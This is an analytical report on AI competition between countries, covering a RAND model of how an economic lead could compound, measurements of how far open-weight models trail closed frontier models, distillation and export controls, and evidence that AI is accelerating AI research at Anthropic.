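Sytsma's RAND study models how an early lead could grow. It defines a decisive economic advantage as a lead that economic feedback keeps widening until the follower can no longer restore the balance. The leader can gain this advantage without intending to dominate anyone, and being much richer doesn't automatically let it force others to obey.

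The model has two blocs, each made up of one or more countries. It tracks the gaps between them in technology (x), deployment (z) and hardware (h). Each gap is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the leader's level to the follower's. A gap of 0 means the two are equal, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means it has a hundred times as much.

Deployment here means the labour that AI adds to the workforce. If a bloc has *a* AI workers per person, and each is η times as productive as a human, its effective workforce per person is 1 + ηa. For example, two AI workers per person, each three times as productive as a human, would give an effective workforce of 7 per person. The deployment gap compares this number in the two blocs.

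With y as the income gap, the yearly changes are:

change in x = φ + λx·x + β·min(z, h)

change in z = ξ + ρ·x + λz·z − τ·max(z − h, 0)

change in h = ψ + μ·y + λh·h

In the first equation, the leader improves its technology faster if it learns from using AI more widely. It can only learn from AI that it has the hardware to run, so the equation uses whichever is smaller, the deployment gap or the hardware gap. In the second, better technology encourages wider use, but a shortage of hardware pushes use back down. In the third, higher income pays for more hardware. Sytsma simulated the model with these values:

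| Parameter | Meaning | Range |
|---|---|---|
| φ, ξ, ψ | The leader's temporary head start in technology, deployment and hardware | 0 to 1 each |
| λx | How fast the technology gap closes by itself (if negative) or widens by itself (if positive) | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| λz | How fast the deployment gap closes as rivals imitate and the leader's market fills up | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λh | How fast the hardware gap closes as rivals build | −0.37 to −0.10 |
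| β | How much wider use improves the technology | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much better technology widens use | 0 to 1 |
| τ | How strongly a hardware shortage holds back deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| μ | How strongly an income lead adds to the hardware lead | 0.003 to 0.1 |
| η | Productivity of an AI worker relative to a human | 1 to 16 |
| α | Capital's share of income | 0.3 |
| δ | Yearly depreciation of capital, which sets the pace when investment is slow | 0.07 to 0.12 |

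Income also depends on ordinary capital, such as buildings and machines. If k is the gap in capital, then

y = αk + (1 − α)(x + z),

with h in place of z when hardware is scarce. Suppose x is 0.2, z is 0.3 and the two blocs have the same capital. The income gap is 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, which makes the leader 42% richer per person. The leader then invests more, and once its lead in capital matches its lead in income, the gap is x + z = 0.5, or 65%. Sytsma runs the model both with investment that adjusts immediately and with investment that takes years. Slow investment delays the growth of the income gap but doesn't prevent it.

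Some of these ranges have better evidence than others. Economists have measured capital's share of income and its depreciation for decades. Sytsma bases λz on the spread of smartphones, which took four years to go from 10% to 50% of users, and λh on the time it takes to build chip factories and data centres. But the effects of use on technology and of technology on use are, in Sytsma's words, "entirely without empirical precedent", so the ranges for β and ρ are guesses, and much of the result depends on them.

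### A growing lead with plentiful hardware

Once the head start has faded, φ, ξ and ψ are zero. If hardware is plentiful, the first two equations become

change in x = λx·x + β·z

change in z = ρ·x + λz·z.

Suppose λx and λz are both negative, so that each gap would close if nothing else affected it. At −0.14, for instance, a gap would halve in about five years. The lead can still grow if wider use improves the technology and better technology widens use, a loop Sytsma calls the development flywheel.

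To see when the loop wins, hold the technology gap at some value x. The deployment gap then settles where the push from better technology equals the pull of imitation, at z = ρx/|λz|, where the bars mean that the minus sign is dropped. A deployment gap of that size adds βρx/|λz| a year to the technology gap, while imitation takes away |λx|x. The technology gap grows if the addition is larger, which is when

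βρ > λxλz.

The right-hand side is positive because it multiplies two negative numbers. No AI system has to improve itself for this condition to hold.

In Sytsma's illustrative "stable gap" case, β is 0.2, ρ is 0.4, μ is 0.05, and λx and λz are both −0.15. With plentiful hardware, βρ is 0.08 and λxλz is only 0.0225, so the gap grows, eventually by about 13% a year, even though imitation alone would halve it in under five years.

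Sytsma's ranges make this condition easy to meet. In those ranges, the pull from imitation is at most 0.30 × 0.36, or about 0.11, while βρ averages 0.25. If Sytsma had capped β and ρ at 0.2, the average βρ would have been 0.01 and most leads would have closed. The condition is useful because it shows what researchers would need to measure, but nobody has good measurements yet.

### A growing lead with scarce hardware

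When the leader wants to deploy more AI than its hardware can run, the hardware gap takes the place of the deployment gap. With fast investment, the income gap is then x + h, so

change in x = λx·x + β·h

change in h = μ·x + (λh + μ)·h.

The same reasoning applies. For a fixed technology gap x, the hardware gap settles at μx/|λh + μ|, provided that λh + μ is negative. It then adds βμx/|λh + μ| a year to the technology gap. The lead grows when

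βμ > λx(λh + μ).

In the stable-gap case, βμ is 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01. The other side is −0.15 × (−0.15 + 0.05) = 0.015, which is larger, so the gap closes. But it closes so slowly, with a half-life of about 32 years, that it looks stable over the 20 years Sytsma simulates.

Plentiful hardware can become scarce if deployment outgrows it. Suppose all three gaps in this case are 0.25 when the head start ends. The deployment gap would begin to grow by 0.0625 a year, while the hardware gap would begin to shrink by 0.0125 a year. Deployment would immediately hit the hardware limit, so the lead would begin to close instead of growing.

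A leader that invests more of its income in hardware can avoid this. If μ is 0.1 instead of 0.05, βμ rises to 0.02 while the other side falls to 0.15 × 0.05 = 0.0075. The gap then grows by about 5% a year even though hardware is scarce. The follower is poorer, so it adds less hardware, runs less AI and learns less from it. Sytsma calls this a hardware moat. The tipping point is a μ of about 0.064, so a fairly small change in how much a country invests could determine whether its lead lasts.

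In these equations, the leader never gains from the shortage itself, although the word "moat" may suggest that it does. The leader learns from the smaller of the deployment and hardware gaps, so a shortage can slow the growth of its lead, here from 13% a year to 5%, but can't speed it up. A leader might gain from a shortage if it bought up most of a limited world supply. The model has no common supply for the two blocs to compete over, and could represent such a purchase only indirectly, through a higher μ.

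Sytsma also suggests that China could gain an advantage through hardware, even without the best models, because it can build infrastructure and deploy technology on a large scale. If so, American export controls that keep China behind in model quality may not be enough to keep it behind economically.

### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times, drawing each parameter at random from its range with every value equally likely. The leader's head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months before it began to fade, and the simulation continued to year 20.

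Leads eventually closed in 20% to 24% of runs, depending on the length of the head start and the speed of investment. The share of runs in which the leader was at least a hundred times as rich as the follower by year 20 ranged from 39% with a three-month head start and slow investment to 62% with a 24-month head start and fast investment. To open a hundredfold gap from equality in 20 years, the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower.

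In the remaining runs, the lead was growing but fell short of a hundredfold gap. The leader was on average only about 30% richer at year 20. Many pairs of countries differ by more than that today, so it would be misleading to count these runs as economic dominance.

Self-reinforcing technology, meaning a positive λx, was present in 96% of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap. Sytsma classified every run with a positive λx as self-reinforcing technology, so other feedback may also have contributed to these gaps. Of the 82 hundredfold cases without it, 80 came from investment in scarce hardware and two from the development flywheel. Flywheels were rare partly because growing deployment usually ran into a hardware limit. The median time to reach a hundredfold gap was about 10 years with self-reinforcing technology and about 14.5 years without it. Some runs with self-reinforcing technology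 took three years.

Sytsma concludes from the 39% to 62% figures that decisive advantages do not require exceptional assumptions. This is hard to accept because λx ranges from −0.30 to 0.50, so 62.5% of the draws are positive, meaning they assume that the technology gap reinforces itself. Sytsma took the top of the range from speculative estimates of how much AI could speed up AI research, and acknowledges that a positive value has no historical precedent.

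In this model, the lead always grows when λx is positive, whatever the other parameters are, so about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs could not have converged. The roughly 840 runs that did converge must all have been among the other 1,500. The lead therefore closed in more than half of the runs without self-reinforcing technology.

The hundredfold gap depends even more heavily on the assumption that technology is self-reinforcing. It appeared in 1,942 of the roughly 2,500 runs with self-reinforcing technology (78%), but in only 82 of the roughly 1,500 without it (5%). Someone who gave self-reinforcing technology a 10% chance and accepted all of Sytsma's other ranges would put the chance of a hundredfold gap at about 13%. If they gave it a 50% chance, the figure would be about 42%.

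The percentages of simulations therefore show how often an outcome follows from the parameter ranges Sytsma chose, not how likely it is to happen. Sytsma similarly describes the results as a guide to the direction and strength of competitive pressures. The conditions for a growing lead are more informative than the percentages because they hold for any parameter values, including any measured later.

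### How well a follower can respond

Sytsma took the runs that ended in a hundredfold gap and tested what would have happened if the follower had acted once the leader was five times as rich. One policy, "full-stack denial", restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and the supplies it needs to expand its infrastructure. In the model, this weakens learning from use, reduces investment in hardware, makes shortages more damaging and slightly lowers λx. The other policy, "ecosystem containment", tries to keep the leader's AI out of third countries through technical standards, procurement rules and limits on access to platforms. The table gives the share of runs in which each policy prevented the hundredfold gap by year 20.

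| Policy | Strength | With self-reinforcing technology | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| | Medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| | Strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| | Medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| | Strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

When strong denial failed to prevent the hundredfold gap, it delayed the gap by an average of 1.3 years with self-reinforcing technology and 6.9 years without it. Containment had little effect in either case. The results without self-reinforcing technology come from only about 80 runs, so their exact percentages deserve little weight.

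Acting earlier generally helped. With self-reinforcing technology, strong denial prevented about a quarter of the hundredfold gaps if the follower acted early, but its success rate fell quickly if the gap had already widened when the follower acted. Sytsma's conclusion that early, weak action beats late, strong action seems too general. Without self-reinforcing technology, timing hardly affected the success of strong denial while the gap was still fairly small, and even at a fivefold gap it worked three times as often as weak denial.

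The policies' poor results against self-reinforcing technology also partly reflect how Sytsma defined them. Even strong denial lowers λx by only 0.06, while the positive values go up to 0.50. A policy that stopped the leader from using AI to improve AI would lower λx much more, though it isn't clear how a follower could impose one. Denial in general has the same problem, because a country with a fifth of the leader's income can cut off the leader's chips only if it controls something that chipmakers need. The model includes neither this condition nor the cost to the follower of imposing the policy.

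### If people remain necessary

Sytsma assumes that AI can eventually replace human labour in every task, but an appendix covers the case where AI is an imperfect substitute. In that case, while people still do most of the work, additional AI labour adds less to output, which weakens any feedback through deployment. The feedback's strength is roughly proportional to AI's share of the effective workforce.

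In the stable-gap case with plentiful hardware, βρ was 0.08 and had to exceed 0.0225 for the lead to grow. If AI supplied half of all effective labour, the feedback would fall to 0.04 and the lead would still grow, but at a quarter it would fall to 0.02 and the lead would close. Sytsma replies that AI's share rises as countries deploy more of it, so the feedback approaches full strength. Imperfect substitution might then only delay a decisive advantage.

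This reply works if enough AI can make up for a shortage of people, but it fails if some human work is indispensable. A hospital with one surgeon can perform only so many operations, however many AI diagnosticians it has, and each added diagnostician helps less than the one before. In an economy like that, the feedback weakens as AI becomes more plentiful. Whether a lead can keep growing would then depend on whether AI and robots can take over the remaining human tasks.

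### If imitation speeds up as the gap widens

The model is linear, so the effect of imitation stays proportional to the gap, however wide it becomes. In practice, a follower that is far behind has more to copy and more reason to copy it. Sytsma accepts that if the effect increased more than proportionally with the gap, fewer leads would grow, and those that did might level off at a very large size.

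In the stable-gap case with plentiful hardware, the lead would stop growing once λx and λz had both fallen from −0.15 to about −0.28. Imitation alone would then halve a gap in two and a half years instead of nearly five. Imitation that fast seems possible for software, which a rival can copy or distil, but less likely for complicated hardware. China's experience with stealth fighters suggests that a follower can also be too far behind to make good use of what it copies. The leader's feedback could also strengthen, if more advanced AI learns more from each hour of use. So it isn't clear whether assuming constant parameters overstates or understates the lead's growth, and any straight-line extrapolation to a hundredfold gap is doubtful because such a gap is so far from present conditions.

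### Trade and allies

Other countries could change the balance by joining one side. Suppose the leader has five times the follower's income, and a group of undecided countries has four times the follower's. If they join the follower, the two sides are equal. Once the leader is a hundred times as rich as the follower, the same countries make little difference. Sytsma acknowledges that the model leaves out third parties and alliances. A bloc can stand for a group of allies, which partly addresses this omission, but countries can't change sides during a simulation, and the blocs don't trade with each other.

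Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers these omissions. It starts from the possibility that AI makes growth accelerate, because a country could spend its output on more AI workers and robots, which would produce still more output. Larger economies would then grow faster than smaller ones. For example, if a country's yearly growth rate were 1% for each unit of output it had, a country with 2 units would start at 2% growth and one with 1 unit would start at 1%. After 25 years the first would have 4 units and the second 1.33, so a twofold lead would have become threefold. After 40 years it would be sixfold. If both grew at the same constant rate, the lead would stay twofold.

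Trade weakens this argument because countries that trade extensively behave more like one large economy. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If the countries producing the rest had the same technology and traded freely among themselves, they would outgrow the United States. A country or bloc would therefore need more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. The United States and its allies already have more than half, and Forethought considers it plausible that the United States could reach that share alone if it led in AI.

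Cutting off trade would also reduce output at first, because no country can make advanced chips by itself and the missing parts of the supply chain would have to be rebuilt. But a bloc with more than half of world output might accept a few years of lower output in return for permanent dominance, or separate from its rivals gradually so that its output never fell.

The spread of technology is a more serious obstacle. American AI companies would want to sell their services abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are. A German manufacturer might use their AI to learn how to build better robots in its existing plants, and those robots could then build more robots in Germany. To prevent this, the American government would have to block very profitable sales by its own companies and keep rivals from reverse-engineering any robots or chips it did allow abroad. Forethought tentatively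 concludes that the leading country could outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it made a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading.

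## How far followers trail the best models

The ability to build advanced AI models has so far spread quickly. On most measures, developers of open-weight models have taken about three to seven months to match the best publicly available closed models, which users can access only through the companies that develop them. Open-weight models haven't taken the lead, because the developers of the best closed models keep releasing better ones.

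### From test scores to months

Measuring a lag requires a scale that covers both old and new models. No single test is enough, because weak models fail nearly every question on a hard test and strong models get nearly everything right on an easy one. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from Epoch AI, puts models that took different tests on the same scale by jointly estimating each test's difficulty and each model's capability. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

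In April 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the open-weight model Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6 in Epoch AI's data. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that level five months earlier, with 153.5, and by April OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro had reached 157.7. Kimi K2.6 therefore had a capability lag of about five months and a capability gap of about six points. The scores are uncertain, and Epoch's range for Kimi K2.6, 148 to 159, is wider than the gap.

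In October 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models were on average three months and about 7 points behind. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, put the average since January 2026 at four months and 8 points. The lags in months seem short for the gaps in points, since at 14 points a year the frontier needs almost seven months to gain 8 points. Edwards and Emberson compare the gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out eight and a half months apart. Uneven release dates may explain some of the mismatch, but it is probably safer to assume that the lag was longer than four months. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the gap had narrowed to 5 points by 1 September, or a little over four months of progress at the same pace.

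The newest figures use a different index, from Artificial Analysis. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted back from the day each open-weight model became available for download to the release of the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high.

| Open-weight model | Developer | Weights public | Lag on that day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta (US) | July 2024 | 71 days |
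| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek (China) | January 2025 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI (China) | July 2026 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI (China) | November 2026 | 64 days |
| Ergo | Amazon (US) | December 2026 | 175 days |

Followers' lag behind the best models shows no steady trend, and each follower's lag is smallest on the day its model is released. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag grew from 64 days on 4 November to 93 days on 3 December only because 29 days had passed. By then the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337.

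All these lags give the age of the closed model that a follower has matched. They don't show how long followers will need to match Fable 5.2, which nobody can know until one of them does.

### China, the United States and home computers

Open-weight models currently trail closed models by about as much as Chinese models trail American ones, because the best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed models are American. *How far behind are open models* (2026) repeated its main analysis using only Chinese open-weight models and found almost the same results for the period from July 2024 onwards. Before then, the Chinese models were notably further behind.

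The United States trails China in open-weight models. By Raschka's count, the best Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed models on 3 December, and the best American one was about six months behind. A company in a third country that wants to run a strong model on its own machines therefore has good reason to choose a Chinese one.

In August 2025, Epoch AI found that people could use a single gaming graphics card, costing under $2,500, to run models at home that were as good as the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. The lag in real use may be somewhat longer, because developers of small models are more likely to optimise them for particular tests.

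The largest open-weight models don't fit on such a card. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would take up 1,400 gigabytes even at half a byte each. That is about 44 times the card's 32 gigabytes of memory. Anyone can download Kimi K3, but running it takes a company's or a university's budget.

### Longer lags on particular tasks

An index averages many abilities, and followers are further behind on some of them. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On 70 short cybersecurity tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. In a long simulated attack on a company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model nearly seven months older.

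Through most of 2025, AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months, so followers had since gained ground. AISI gives less weight to the long exercise because it has fewer tests of that kind. It also can't tell whether GLM-5.2 got stuck because it lacked security skills or because it couldn't keep up a long plan. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity at its release, but still significantly behind the strongest closed American models.

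Two closed models from April, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had meanwhile made some of the largest jumps in cybersecurity that AISI had seen. GLM-5.2 had not matched them, but its successor, GLM-5.3, came close. It scored 160 on a cybersecurity version of the ECI, compared with 162 for GPT-5.5 and 165 for Mythos Preview. By October, the leading closed models had reached 171, and Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts the lag that month at six to seven months. AISI and Epoch AI used different tests, so their figures don't show that the lag grew between July and October.

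Followers are also about seven months behind at reasoning about photographs of IKEA furniture being assembled, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The best scores on this test rose from 28% to 80% in ten months. If progress was steady, a seven-month lag is a gap of about 36 percentage points, so a follower could fail more often than not at a task the leader usually gets right. But the test has only 60 photographs, from three pieces of furniture.

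On longer tasks, Mozilla estimates that open models trail closed ones by 4.4 months. The estimate uses data from the evaluator METR, which measures how long a task AI can complete, based on the time it would take a human. The task length that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lag means the best closed model can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open model can (2^(4.4/5.5)). Mozilla also finds that the task length for open models has been doubling faster, every 3.9 months. Mozilla has long supported open-source software, but the underlying measurements are METR's.

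### Why public scores may flatter followers

Developers can train on the questions of a public test, deliberately or by accident. *How far behind are open models* checks for this by comparing nine tests with public questions to eight with private ones. For each test, it sets a series of thresholds, usually five percentage points apart, and counts the months between the first closed model and the first open model to cross each one. In May 2026, open models were four to six months behind on the public tests and eight to ten months behind on the private ones.

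The larger figure may be somewhat too high. Testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and a badly configured host can make a model look worse than it is. OpenAI also had access to material from one of the private tests, which may have helped its closed models. But both kinds of test showed the lag growing after DeepSeek-R1 came out in January 2025, and hosting problems seem unlikely to explain that growth on the public tests.

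A developer can also draw attention to the tests on which its model does best. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, the model scored 84.5% on one cybersecurity test, beating both Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). But Epoch AI's broader cybersecurity index put the model six to seven months behind.

Open-weight models seem to trail the leading closed models by more on real work than on most tests. In an October round of tests on its own work, Epoch AI found that the leading closed models did best on well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, but open-weight models struggled even with those. Epoch AI is one small organisation, and others have had better results. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) says that nobody used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work, whereas GLM-5.3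 and Kimi K3 can do much of the coding and agent work that made Anthropic rich. Followers may therefore have become far more useful without catching up much.

### Models the public cannot use

Published figures also leave out models that developers withhold from the public. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could attack software with little human help, but it gave access only to trusted organisations so that they could fix flaws first. According to Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, these organisations found more than 10,000 flaws before GLM-5.3 made similar abilities available to everyone about five months later. Fasano and colleagues work at Anthropic, which has an interest in showing that its restrictions were worthwhile. Even so, the case shows that a lead of a few months can be useful if the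 leading developer plans how to use it.

The measured lag is too short because it leaves out restricted models. Raschka counts only publicly available models, and by that count Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind Claude Fable 5, which came out in June. If the restricted Mythos Preview was already as capable as Fable 5 in April, Ergo's true lag was between seven and eight months. Anthropic must also have had Mythos Preview for some time before announcing it.

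Followers also hold models back, which makes the measured lag longer than the real one. Z.ai at first gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners, and Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 as a service before it published the weights. These delays partly offset the effect of the leaders' secrecy on the measured lag, but outsiders can't tell by how much.

### Keeping up with a tenth of the compute

Followers are surprisingly close given how much less compute they have. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Anthropic's spending has since reached nearly $10 billion a quarter and is growing fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, while OpenAI's is growing threefold. If Anthropic kept growing at that rate and a follower's budget only doubled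 each year, a tenfold gap would become twentyfold in one year and fortyfold in two.

Better training methods explain part of the followers' success. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold each year. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute that relied on this alone would match the leader's present model after

ln(10) / ln(6) ≈ 1.3 years,

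or about 15 months. Followers actually take closer to four months on the main indexes. In four months, methods improve by a factor of only about 1.8, so followers must find a further saving of five or six times somewhere else.

This calculation assumes that training compute differs as much as total spending does, which seems roughly right for at least one pair of models. By Epoch AI's rough estimates, GPT-5 took about 11 times as much training compute as Kimi K2.5, which came out nearly six months later and scored about two points lower.

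Epoch AI thinks the leaders probably innovate faster than followers, even though followers have more need of efficient methods and DeepSeek has invented some good ones. Testing new methods takes compute, which the leaders have more of, and AI companies spend most of their compute on experiments. The leaders can also pay more for talent. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, about twice as much as their counterparts at DeepSeek even after adjusting for purchasing power.

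Followers can copy a method even when the leader publishes little about it. A small academic team built a program similar to AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. The team had little more than an outline of the design to work from. Their program scored 80% on a test where AlphaFold 2 scored 90%. Several companies also built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one.

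A follower that learns a method on the day a rival releases a model still has to train its own, which might take three months. MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, so copying evidently hasn't replaced their own research. Leaders can copy too, especially from followers that publish their models and papers.

Distillation favours followers more clearly, because the leader has already paid for the model that produces the answers. It also needs fairly little data. DeepSeek used about 4 billion tokens to distil R1 into smaller models. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of training on Claude's answers, and MiniMax allegedly had at least 10 million exchanges with Claude. At around 10,000 tokens each, that would be 100 billion tokens, or 25 times as much as DeepSeek used to distil R1.

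How much of the teacher model's performance a student model keeps depends on the student's size and on the test, as DeepSeek's results for R1 and three of the smaller models show. AIME and MATH test mathematics, and GPQA tests graduate-level science with multiple-choice questions.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
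| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student model scores nearly as well as its teacher on MATH, but on GPQA it does little better than the roughly 25% expected from guessing. Distillation can therefore make a follower look closer to the best models than it is if the tests are easy or narrow.

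Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation lets a developer approach the frontier's broad abilities with several times less compute, but not ten times less. That is about the size of the saving left unexplained above, so distillation and general progress together could account for the lag. But efficient engineering could produce the same saving, so distillation may not be the cause.

### Kimi K3 and the dispute over distillation

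In *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (February 2026), Nathan Lambert, a researcher who has built open models, thought that constant distillation probably explained much of how open models kept up, although it was becoming less relevant as models learned more from their own trial and error. He expected open models to stay six to nine months behind the best models.

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 came out in July and ranked third on Artificial Analysis's main index, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Lambert now concluded in the newsletter Interconnects that distillation had contributed relatively little, if anything, and that the lag had shrunk to perhaps three to five months. In his view, Moonshot succeeded by doing the same things as American companies, but more efficiently. Moonshot says that changes to K3's architecture, data and training made it about 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2.

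Kimi K3 came out a year after K2, and its 2.5-fold gain is smaller than the roughly sixfold improvement that Epoch AI estimates the whole field makes in a year. The two figures may not measure quite the same thing, but a 2.5-fold gain doesn't explain how Moonshot AI moved closer to the leaders. The company could have used more compute, better data, distillation or some combination of these.

Chinese developers may have been helped partly by having fewer customers to serve, which let them use more of their chips for training. If so, they will lose some of this advantage as they gain customers. Demand for K3 was so high that Moonshot AI had to stop accepting new subscribers. Lambert also suggests that catching up is cheaper than advancing the frontier, which would help followers only until they reached it.

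K3's high rank can't show what Moonshot AI trained it on, and a model trained on another model's outputs can sometimes outperform that model. But K3 is good evidence that Chinese companies do more than copy, because nobody can learn how to train a model with 2.8 trillion parameters just by asking Claude questions.

A better test is whether followers can match a model whose answers they can't get. Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos Preview, yet GLM-5.3 came close to it in cybersecurity, which suggests that followers don't need answers from the very best model. But GLM-5.3's developers could still have trained it on answers from other strong models, such as GPT-5.5, so this test isn't conclusive either.

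In April, Epoch AI thought the capability gap between the United States and China was unlikely to narrow much within two or three years, partly because of American export controls on chips. Zhipu AI's chief executive, Tang Jie, had said the gap might be widening. Public indexes have shown it narrowing since then, but half a year is too short to show that compute has stopped mattering.

### Rules meant to slow the spread

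The United States temporarily put Claude Fable 5 under an export control in 2026. Export controls on a closed model can, in principle, stop foreign developers from using or distilling it. If the control was meant to keep others from matching Fable 5's capability, it worked for a few months at most. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which anyone can download, outscored Fable 5 on Raschka's index in November, five months after Fable 5 came out. Nobody knows whether Moonshot would have reached that level sooner without the control.

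Washington also debated a ban on open-weight models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla. Lambert had argued that restrictions would leave Americans with guarded models while attackers abroad used Chinese ones to probe American defences. The White House did introduce voluntary reviews of some closed frontier models for cybersecurity risks, but these reportedly don't cover open ones (The Next Web, *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*). If the reviews delay closed models, they will shorten the followers' lag.

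On 16 October 2026 China proposed its own export restrictions on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft would cover the deployment of restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' use of Chinese models through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It would exempt technology already public through papers or open-source releases, and simplify licensing for open-source exports. Until the final list takes effect, exporters must register the listed technologies in advance.

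These exemptions fit China's stated policy, since Xi Jinping publicly committed the country to open-source AI in July. Moonshot AI still published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, less than three weeks after the draft. If a final version made Chinese companies keep their best models closed, China's lag behind the United States might stay the same while everyone else fell further behind, because the strongest open-weight model left would be Amazon's Ergo.

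## Whether AI-assisted research widens the lead

AI companies now use their own models to write code, run experiments and analyse the results, so a better model can speed up the research that produces the next one. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how, given enough compute, this could lead to an AI system that designs its own successor, though the company says it has not reached that point.

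Whether this feedback widens the lead depends on who gets the speed-up. Suppose the frontier gains 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index and a follower is four months behind, which makes a gap of 4.7 points. AI then doubles the leader's pace to 28 points a year. A year later, the follower's position could be any of these:

| Who speeds up | Capability gap | Capability lag |
|---|---|---|
| Leader and follower at the same time | 4.7 points | 2 months |
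| The follower, four months after the leader | 9.3 points | 4 months |
| Only the leader | 18.7 points | 8 months |

Followers speed up at the same time as the leader if they can rent its best model for their research, and later if they first have to build an equally good one. The lead keeps growing only if the leader has something that followers can't rent, copy or rebuild. In that case the lag would reach 14 months by the end of the second year.

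METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much a better model helps. METR gave people eight hours to make a training script run faster, and randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 matched the others' eight-hour results in about 4.4 hours, which makes them 1.8 times as fast. This was a pilot on one task with an easily measured result. Anthropic sells both models, so a follower could get the same benefit unless an export control or the company denied it access.

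### Anthropic's doubled pace

The best evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before.

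Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which includes models the company hasn't released. Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because it tunes its models less closely to the tests than its rivals do.

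METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. On that estimate, if Anthropic's pace doubled, it would have risen by about 20% without AI's help. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) notes that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year.

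Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". So Anthropic, at least, thinks its rivals don't yet know everything behind its progress. The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks, the most useful information for judging whether the acceleration will last.

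Outsiders may also learn late that a leader is speeding up. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic's public risk report in August understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

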